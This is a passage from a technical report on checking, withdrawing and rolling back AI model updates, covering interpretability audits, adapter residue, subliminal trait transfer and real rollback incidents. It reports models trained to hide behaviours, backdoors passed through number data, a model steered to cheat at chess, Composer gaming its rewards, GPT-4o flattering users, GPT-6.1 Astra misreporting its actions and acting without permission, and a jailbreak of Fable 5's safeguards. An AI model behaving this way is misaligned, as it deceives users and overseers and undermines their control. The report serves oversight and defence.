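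They then trained adapters to report whether an update had made a model safer or riskier in each category. The adapters also worked on models and categories left out of the training. Their reports are closer to what an operator needs to know about a weekly update, though they cover only the kinds of harm that the safety tests measure. Training an adapter also requires many labelled updates to the same base model. An operator with one update to check could run the 1,523 prompts instead.

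Another option is a separate model that reads signals and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one that can read the difference between the old and new models' signals on a harmless prompt. The paper reports that this model recognized an update trained on risky financial advice, and did about as well as existing interpretability tools on a set of models with emergent misalignment.

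Such a reader can develop blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles further on models that kept a particular word secret. The oracles became unable to report the word that had been present throughout their training, although the researchers had expected them to become specialists. The word was still detectable in the oracles' internal signals, so the failure was in turning it into an answer. An operator who retrains a reader on each week's model could cause the same problem without noticing, and should test the reader on planted examples after each retraining.

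### Blind audits

The strictest test of a tool is whether it helps an investigator find an unknown fault in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this test, built from Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to confess it. The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. The audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

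| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically written user turns for the model to complete | 53.2% |
| Chat and many automatically written openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |

The three best tools work only through the model's text. Tools that read internal signals helped on some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

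Part of the trouble was that the investigator agent used the evidence poorly. In one model that faked solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of such tools heavily because it was too long and noisy for the agent.

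AuditBench is weaker evidence about methods that compare two versions. Its tools examined only the updated model, not the weight delta or the difference between old and new signals. An operator who has just trained an update has both versions, so could do better. The planted behaviours were also narrow, as AuditBench acknowledges, although half the conversations used to train some of the models were ordinary chat.

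Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of investigator their introspection adapter and report a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In the current AuditBench results, the best tool scores 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point, though the figures may not come from identical versions of the test. The investigator also gets ten guesses per model with little penalty for wrong ones, whereas a team in a real investigation would have to follow up the other nine.

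### What a small or separate delta makes easier

Few of these methods depend on how the operator stored the update:

| Method | What the overseer needs | Does the update have to be isolated? |
|---|---|---|
| Main directions of the delta | Both sets of weights and sample traffic | No |
| Average signal difference | Both models and random text | No |
| Crosscoder | Both models and enough text to train it | No |
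| Introspection adapter | The updated model and many labelled updates to the same base | No |
| Reading a rank-1 adapter's activity | The adapter, unmerged | Yes |

Most of these tools also work on a dense update if the operator in the weekly example saved a checkpoint before and after week two. Isolation mainly reduces the amount of material to examine. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so a monitor that tracks the strongest 20 covers all of them. With a full-rank delta for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the same monitor would miss 4,076 directions, although most of them might be very weak.

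Some adapters are simpler than their rank suggests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded what an adapter in one layer added to the model's signal at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated account of the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these additions pointed in the same or exactly opposite directions. An overseer could study such an adapter as a single vector whose strength varies with the input. The published comparison left out one task, which involved a backdoor.

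Rank-1 adapters have this simplicity by design. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained one on every matrix of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement on reasoning tests. The adapter's activity at each token is one number per matrix, or 448 numbers in total. The researchers argue that such an adapter exposes signals that full fine-tuning would spread over far more weights.

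A single number is easy to record but may stand for several things. The TopKLoRA paper notes that a rank-1 adapter's one direction has to carry everything the update does to its matrix, and that its activity is only about as easy to interpret as an ordinary neuron's. It also describes how Turner and colleagues linked a sudden rotation of a rank-1 adapter's output direction during training to the start of emergent misalignment. Isayama and colleagues later saw the same rotation when training on harmless data, so the rotation alone is not a reliable sign of misalignment. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* found that lowering the rank did not bring an adapter's features closer to the base model's, since the angle between them was about 74 degrees at every rank it tested.

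An unmerged adapter also keeps its contribution separate from the base model's while the model runs. Yoshida and colleagues use this separation in DAIA, a version of their reporting adapter. At each adapted matrix, DAIA receives the base model's output $W_0x$ and the update's contribution $BAx$ as separate inputs, whereas earlier introspection adapters used only $x$. DAIA generally gave better reports than the standard design. With a merged or dense update, an operator who had kept the original weights could calculate the same two inputs, but would need to hold a second set of weights in memory.

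## Why removing an update may leave its effects behind

Suppose the operator has traced the unsafe security setting to week two's adapter and unloads it. This removes the adapter's contribution to the model's calculations, but it doesn't reverse what happened during the weeks the adapter ran before anyone noticed the fault. In that time, the operator trained later updates on top of it, the model wrote text that may have gone into new training data, and users acted on the model's advice.

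### Later updates trained with the faulty one active

One update can come to depend on another. Suppose one of the base model's outputs is 0, and update A adds 1 to it. The operator then trains update B, with A active, on examples where the output should be 3. A already supplies 1, so B learns to add 2.

| Updates switched on | B trained with A active | B trained on the bare base |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
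| B only | 2 | 3 |

Removing A leaves an output of 2, while training B alone would have produced 3. B's values therefore depend on A's training data, even if the operator never trained B on that data.

The leftover error can also push the model too far the other way. If week three's data contains sound security advice, week three's adapter may learn to counteract week two's. After week two's adapter is removed, that correction remains, and the model might warn users against safe settings.

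Researchers often train adapters in this way. In the version of their 20-fact experiment without merging, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues froze all earlier adapters, kept them active, and trained only the newest. *Elytra* (2025) uses the same approach to add security adapters to vision models. Leaving out the part specific to security, it chooses adapter $\ell$ by

$$\min_{\Delta_\ell}\ L\Big(\theta+\sum_{i<\ell}\Delta_i+\Delta_\ell\Big),$$

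where $\theta$ is the base model and $L$ is the training loss. Each adapter is thus a correction to the base plus everything trained before it.

The dependence follows from the mathematics, but its size in real language models is unknown. No one appears to have published a test that removes one adapter from the middle of such a sequence and compares the result with retraining. The closest evidence comes from unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies methods that try to remove data from models trained in several stages, using only gradients computed on that data. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that the outcome depends on the order of the earlier stages, so a method that ignores this order can't always reproduce the model that retraining would have given.

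### Two remedies and their costs

The operator can avoid the dependence by training every update against the base model alone. B then adds 3, and the answer is still right after A is withdrawn. But with both updates active the output is 4, and no training run has corrected the combination. B also can't build on A. If the week-two update teaches the model a new product's name and the week-three update teaches it how to configure the product, the week-three data has to teach the name again.

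Alternatively, the operator can train in sequence and, after a withdrawal, retrain everything that came later. This removes the dependence, but the cost grows with the age of the fault. Withdrawing week two after week five means retraining three adapters, while withdrawing it after a full year means retraining 50. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of $n$ updates, the average number to retrain is

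$$\frac{n-1}{2},$$

or 25.5 for a year of weekly updates.

A compromise is to switch earlier adapters off at random while training a new one. Shilov and colleagues did something similar so that their model would work without its biology part. In the example, suppose A is active for half of B's training and the loss is the squared error. B then learns to add 2.5, so the output is 3.5 with A and 2.5 without it. The error after removing A is half as large, but the output is now also wrong while A is active. A real adapter might do better than this fixed number because it can respond differently when A has changed its inputs.

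### Shared parts that adjusted to the module

Removing an expert can leave its effects on the router in place. Suppose a developer tunes the router rows for a news expert and a fiction expert together. On narrative journalism, the fiction expert originally scores 2.0 and the public expert 1.5. The news expert handles such text better, so the tuning raises its score and lowers the fiction expert's to 1.0. If a publisher then withdraws the news expert, the public expert outranks the fiction expert on such text, although the fiction expert would still rank higher if the publisher had never taken part. FlexOlmo's guarantee of complete removal therefore covers only the version without joint router tuning.

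The claim that a router may retain effects of a removed update is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Roland and colleagues tested shared weights that had been trained alongside a removable module, and found little trace of the module after removing it.

Merging creates a more obvious dependence. If the operator merged week two's adapter into the base and trained week three's on the result, restoring the clean base leaves week three's adapter attached to a model it was not trained on. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found a public adapter whose listing gave the wrong version of Llama 3. Applying the adapter to that version produced visible but meaningless changes in behaviour. It also found that two of four candidate adapters for a Mistral model had an undisclosed mismatch of this kind.

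The paper warns that an adapter that doesn't match its base model can make a merge appear to have caused forgetting. An operator could make the same mistake after withdrawing an update. If the model gets worse, the operator should check that every remaining adapter matches the restored base before concluding that the withdrawn update did lasting damage.

### Reversing edits without the original weights

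Research on knowledge edits, which change a model's weights to replace chosen facts, provides the most direct tests of whether a removed update leaves effects behind. Several groups have studied the case where only the edited model is available.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, worked mainly with ROME, an editing method that adds a rank-1 change to one matrix. They expected the edit to dominate the strongest directions of the edited matrix, so they used singular value decomposition to drop the strongest $k$:

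$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{i}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W_{\text{reversed}}=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

They tested 310 edits, one at a time, and compared the model's next token with the ones it had given before and after the edit. At the value of $k$ that restored the most original answers, the results were approximately as follows:

| Model | Directions dropped | Original answer | Edited answer | Neither |
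|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 15 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 13 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Removing an edit was easier than restoring what it had replaced. Llama originally completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". The edit changed the answer to soccer, and reversing the edit changed it to "for the New York Jets". The figures are somewhat optimistic, because someone without the original model couldn't check which $k$ works best. Reversal was also harder after 1,000 simultaneous edits with MEMIT, where the best settings restored 47% to 67% of the original answers, depending on the model.

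Dropping whole directions removes every edit at once. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to withdraw some edits and keep the rest. They multiplied each entry of the strongest directions by a gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates so that the model's answers on the unwanted facts matched those of a reference model with those directions removed entirely. They also penalized changes at words other than the fact's subject.

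Researchers made 100 edits and then withdrew 50 of them. For comparison, they also tried editing those 50 facts back towards the reference model's answers. In the tests of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on CounterFact, a benchmark of altered facts, only 21% to 28% of the model's answers on the 50 facts matched the original model's before the withdrawal.

| Editing method | Withdrawn facts that match the original model, gates | The same, editing back | Other edits unchanged, gates | The same, editing back |
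|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| MEMIT | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |

When gates were used to withdraw MEMIT edits, the model gave a different answer on nearly half of the facts it was supposed to keep. Editing back did less damage here, though gates usually preserved more on a second benchmark, ZsRE. Part of the problem was that the reference model, which served as the target, matched the original model on only 79%, 61% and 51% of the withdrawn facts. An operator who had logged the original model's answers could use those as the target instead.

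An edit that restores a model's old answer may still leave other changes behind. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a test for this called Round-Edit, which takes questions with several right answers, changes one answer to another, and then changes it back. The test then compares the model's probabilities for all the right answers with the original ones. Suppose a model gave an actor's two professions probabilities of 50% and 40% before the edits, and 90% and 5% after them. Someone who checked only the top answer would conclude that the reversal had worked perfectly. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses a longer sequence, teaching a model 1,000 correct facts, then false versions, then the correct ones again, to see how each round affects the next.

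### Telling residue from what the model already knew

A behaviour that persists after an update is withdrawn may have come from the base model rather than the update. Research on edits shows that a model can retain earlier knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trains a prefix, a short sequence placed before the prompt, to restore an edited model's original answers without changing its weights. In one example, the edited model called a quarterback a midfielder, but gave the correct position again when the prefix was added.

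*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trains a single mask that reverses edits to many different facts by switching off some of the edited weights. The paper concludes that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT may suppress old knowledge without erasing it. If so, an old answer that returns comes from knowledge the model still had, not from residue of the edit, and an operator shouldn't rely on such edits to remove dangerous knowledge.

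To measure residue, the operator needs to compare the model after the withdrawal with one that never had the update:

$$\text{residue}=f(\text{after withdrawal})-f(\text{trained without the update})$$

Suppose the share of answers that recommend the unsafe setting was 5% before week two, 90% with week two's adapter active, and 30% after the operator withdrew it. To find how much of the remaining 25-point increase came from week two, the operator can retrain weeks three to five without it. If the retrained model gives 22%, then 17 of those points have another source, such as a forum archive in week four's data, and the other 8 are residue from week two. Single training runs vary, so the operator would need several to be confident of a difference that small.

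### What the model wrote before the withdrawal

Text that a model writes can carry an update's effects into later models. *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt selected that personality, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. OpenAI notes that later training can spread such a habit further, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

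According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The other third of mentions came from responses without that personality, so switching it off would not have stopped them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that development of GPT-5.5 was already under way by the time OpenAI found the cause.

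*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measures this kind of inheritance. A harness is the software that manages an agent's prompts and tools. The researchers improved a harness, recorded agents working in it, and trained adapters on the recordings. They then put the adapted models back in the original harness. On tasks held back for testing, the better adapters raised two models' scores by 0.126 and 0.131. The smaller model delivered a result in 78% of runs, up from 55%.

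The inherited effect came from the content of the recordings. When the researchers shuffled the agents' outputs among the training examples, the resulting adapter scored 0.227 below the unadapted model. The effect was useful here, but agents could presumably pass on a faulty habit the same way.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering an unwanted behaviour out of generated text may not stop it from passing to a model trained on that text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a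 "student" model on what remains, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the cat.

In the original experiments, the trait passed between models derived from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. A toy model with two weights shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose its output on number prompts is $w_1+0.5w_2$, and its liking for cats is $w_2$. Making the teacher like cats raises $w_2$ by 1, which raises its number output by 0.5. A student with the same starting weights learns to match that output by gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the output:

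$$\Delta w=(0.4,\ 0.2),\qquad 0.4+0.5\times 0.2=0.5$$

The student now matches the teacher's numbers and has also acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student were a different model, with a number output of $w_1-0.5w_2$, the same training would lower $w_2$ by 0.2.

Later work found weaker transfer between different models too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

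*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained larger models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Afterwards, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Each setting had only one run. An operator's successive updates normally share a base model, which is the condition under which transfer is strongest.

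Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. The system prompt can matter too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original 8.9%. Tests for an inherited trait should therefore include the prompts used in training.

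A model can pass on traits more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with a backdoor that made a model answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a second adapter on number sequences from that model, using the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. With the second adapter, the model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Deleting the first adapter would not remove the backdoor from the second.

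In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to tamper with chess games in order to cheat. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers say their results prove that such transfer is possible, not how often it happens. Some effects were weak or absent when the student trained on the teacher's sampled text instead of its probabilities.

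If an operator finds that a withdrawn adapter was active when the model generated training data, the cautious response is to discard all of that data, including the parts that look harmless. The operator can then regenerate the data without the adapter and retrain the updates that used the discarded data.

### Notes, files, actions and beliefs

A deployed agent also leaves effects outside any model's weights. While week two's adapter was active, the agent might have written the unsafe setting into configuration files, saved a note that a customer prefers it, and summarized a long conversation as if the setting were settled. After the adapter's withdrawal, the base model may read the note and repeat the advice. A test with empty prompts would miss this problem because it comes from the saved note, not the weights.

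Text in a prompt can override what a model would otherwise answer. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) studies edits made only by stating a changed fact in the prompt, and reports that specially trained tokens can restore the original outputs. An operator with access to the notes can delete the bad ones, but has to find them first. Searching for the name of the setting would miss a summary that reads only "keep the current configuration".

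The operator can't undo some effects of an update. They can correct a configuration file but can't take back an email, and a user who learned a setting from the model may keep using it and recommend it to others. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of a withdrawn update's influence persists this way.

### Copies held by others

As with FlexOlmo's experts, withdrawing an update doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. An operator who publishes a faulty adapter can publish the file's fingerprint and ask anyone with a matching file to delete it. But if someone has merged the adapter into a model, or converted the merged model to another number format, the resulting file still contains the update and has a different fingerprint. The poor labelling that *Audit Before You Merge* found in public adapters would make such copies harder to trace.

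Outsiders can also train their own models on a service's outputs, and those models can inherit some of an update's effects even if the outsiders never had its weights. Copies of withdrawn adapters are known to survive, but no one seems to have studied how many people keep using them or delete them when asked.

### What the operator needs to log

An operator can undo these effects only if the records show where they went. The record of each module's data, training recipe and parent version covers the later updates that need retraining. Most of the other effects call for further records:

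| Record | Use after a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Router rows and other shared parts before each joint tuning | Restoring them and repeating the tuning |
| The modules active when a model generated each training example | Discarding or regenerating the affected data |
| The modules active when an agent wrote each note, summary or file, or took an action | Finding what to delete, correct or review |
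| Everyone who received the weights, and the fingerprint of each file | Requesting deletion |
| The model's answers to a fixed set of questions before each update | Checking for residue |

The operator in the weekly example could use these records to list every update, training example and stored note produced while week two's adapter was active. The operator could then disable the affected notes immediately and retrain the dependent adapters in order.

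A log of which module influenced which note or action contains information about users, who may want the operator to delete it long before anyone discovers a fault. The operator could keep only the module versions, the time and a pointer to the stored item. That would be enough to find a note that still exists, but not to work out what advice a user received in a conversation that the operator has since deleted.

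## Rolling back deployed models in practice

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of rolling back a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

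The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

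By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning every user to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, several days after the rollback began, OpenAI attributed it to the combination of changes, but described this as an early assessment.

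OpenAI restored a whole version instead of removing one change, partly because the changes had gone into a single trained model, with no separate feedback component to switch off. Removing the suspect reward would have meant training and testing another model, while the previous version was ready to use. The rollback also removed the improvements to memory and the fresher data. With separate modules, OpenAI could have kept both, but only if it had known which module to remove.

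OpenAI then changed its launch process. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. The company said it was adding tests for flattery and considering letting volunteers try models early. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

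### Faults outside the weights

A drop in quality can look like the result of a bad weight update even when the weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude models.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when the system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got consistently poor answers while others noticed nothing.

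Another fault, a wrong setting on one type of processor, occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from new code for choosing the next token. Anthropic had removed an old workaround because it thought the underlying problem was solved, but the workaround had also been hiding a different bug that could drop the most probable token for some batch sizes.

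Anthropic normally releases changes to a small "canary" group first. It ran its usual tests, but they missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, which affected the company's programming assistant in March and April 2026. First, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once from conversations idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

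| Fault | What had changed | Remedy | Time until the remedy began |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Weights | Return to the previous version | 4 days |
| Claude, misdirected requests | Routing | Corrected routing | 30 days |
| Claude, stray characters | Server setting | Return to the old setting | 8 days |
| Claude, dropped tokens | Token-selection code | Return to the old code, one model at a time | 10 days for the first model |
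| Claude Code, less reasoning | Default setting | Return to the old default | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Handling of stored text | Bug fix | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short answers | System prompt | Removal of the instruction | 4 days |

Only one of these seven faults was in the weights. The sample is too small, and too dependent on what two companies chose to publish, to show how common each cause is. But it shows that an operator who responds to every complaint by restoring old weights will sometimes change the wrong thing. To help locate a fault, an operator can run the current weights with the earlier prompt and software, then run the earlier weights with the current prompt and software. In the Claude Code case, requests through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which suggested the fault was in the product around the model.

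### Suspended and cancelled releases

An operator can also withdraw a model without replacing it with an earlier version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

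The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Anthropic is an interested party, but it says it tested this on several models, including some from other companies.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The service sends blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic therefore addressed the problem without reverting Fable 5 to older weights. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked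 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had nothing to roll back (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches, so the cancellation fits the change it promised after the GPT-4o rollback. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release*, reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

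Stopping a release before launch is much simpler than reversing it afterward, because no customer depends on the model yet and it has left no notes or files in customers' accounts that could outlast it.

### Models that change every few hours

Some services update their weights far more often than ChatGPT does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. Training can adjust all the weights. If the new checkpoint shows no significant regression on a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

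In an A/B test, this training made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in their code. But Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

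Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor would go back to an earlier checkpoint. Saving the checkpoints would be easy, especially if the operator stored only the changed weights. Choosing one would be harder. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a fault discovered after three days could be present in about 14 of them. A habit such as avoiding edits may also grow a little with each cycle, so there may be no single bad update to remove.

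Rolling back would also disrupt training. The method works best when the model learns from its own recent sessions, and the most recent sessions would come from the withdrawn checkpoints. Cursor would probably have to discard those sessions and collect new ones. If it restored old weights but kept the faulty reward, the model could learn the same habit again.

### Releasing an update in stages

An operator can reduce the need for a rollback by exposing an update to real requests gradually. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers, so the operator can compare the two without putting anyone at risk. A shadow run is less informative about long conversations, because the user is replying to the old version. For an agent, the operator has to block the new version's real actions, or both versions might send the same email.

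The next step is to give the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the faults that matter. Suppose 5% of conversations with the old version end in a complaint, and the new version raises this to 6%. With $n$ conversations on each version, the typical chance error in the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95+0.06\times0.94}{n}}.$$

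With 1,000 conversations each, the error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the difference. With 10,000, the error falls to about 0.3 points, and the increase becomes fairly clear.

Some faults take time to appear. A flattering answer may please someone today and lead to a bad decision next month. For any change that could make the model less capable, Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which the change has to run for a while before it spreads further.

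Before the release starts, the operator should write down what would trigger a rollback, such as a rise in unsafe answers above a chosen limit, and who can order one. Otherwise, people may argue about this while a faulty model is still in use. In the GPT-4o case, a trigger based on a drop in users' approval would have failed, because the trial users liked the new version. An operator needs at least some measures that don't depend on the reward used in training. These could include tests of whether an update stayed within its declared scope.

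A decline in one measure need not lead to a rollback. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers, and released the update despite lower scores on factual accuracy and health questions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six measures in OpenAI's own safety document. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on a harder version fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

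That may have been a reasonable trade, since the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model. But the published documents included no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, so outsiders could see some of the downside but had no measurement of the benefit. If an operator decides in advance how much accuracy to give up for a better tone, others can hold it to that decision.

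### What to restore along with the weights

Old weights may not work properly in a service that has changed around them. Each release therefore needs a record of the full configuration:

- the weights and any active modules, with a fingerprint for each file
- the system prompt and the default settings
- the routing rules, the serving software and the number format
- the safety classifiers
- the form and location of stored memories

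Restoring everything on the list is not always right either. An operator who restores last month's safety classifier may reopen a hole that has since been closed. But keeping newer components can also cause problems. If OpenAI had left its emergency instructions against flattery in place after the rollback, they could have made the older GPT-4o too blunt, because they were written for a different model. The safest version to restore is a combination of components that has already run in public, with later security fixes added and tested.

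Stored state needs to be handled separately from the model itself. Deleting every memory saved since the update would remove plenty of harmless information, but keeping them all could bring the fault back through a saved note. The operator can use the records of active modules described in the previous section to review only the memories that the faulty version wrote.

During a rollback that takes a day, both versions are in use. The operator should log which version answers each request so that investigators can tell which one a complaint is about. A user may begin a conversation with the faulty version and continue it with the restored one, whose answers may be influenced by the earlier ones. Starting a new conversation avoids this but loses the context.

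### Turning an update down instead of off

A rollback doesn't have to be complete. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, present a model with about 2 billion weights that chooses among options listed by a program, for example whether a refund is within company policy. They trained all its weights, then made the strength of the update adjustable:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\theta_0+\lambda\Delta,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

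Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint and $\Delta$ is the weight delta. Setting $\lambda=1$ applies the full update, and setting $\lambda=0$ restores the starting checkpoint bit for bit. If a fault appears in use, the operator can try a value in between.

This update is dense, so exact rollback depends on a saved checkpoint, not on isolating the update. Cheng and colleagues argue that rolling back requires no new qualification tests. That is true of the weights if the starting checkpoint has already passed those tests, but prompts and software may have changed since.

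Intermediate settings do need testing, because behaviour doesn't always change in proportion to the weights. Suppose the old model prefers a safe setting to an unsafe one by 2 points, and the updated model prefers the unsafe one by 1 point. If the score changes in a straight line, the safe setting's lead is

$$2-3\lambda.$$

When $\lambda$ is reduced from 1 to 0.7, the model still gives the unsafe answer, but at 0.6 it gives the safe one. In a real network, the score may not change linearly with $\lambda$, and a value that fixes one answer may make another worse.

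Scaling down an update weakens its good and bad effects together, as Usama and Qadir found with an adapter. It is therefore best used as a temporary measure, for example when removing the update entirely would also remove a security fix that users need.

### Ten modules and 1,024 configurations

Separate modules give an operator more choices during an incident, but somebody has to test them. Ten modules that can each be on or off make

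$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

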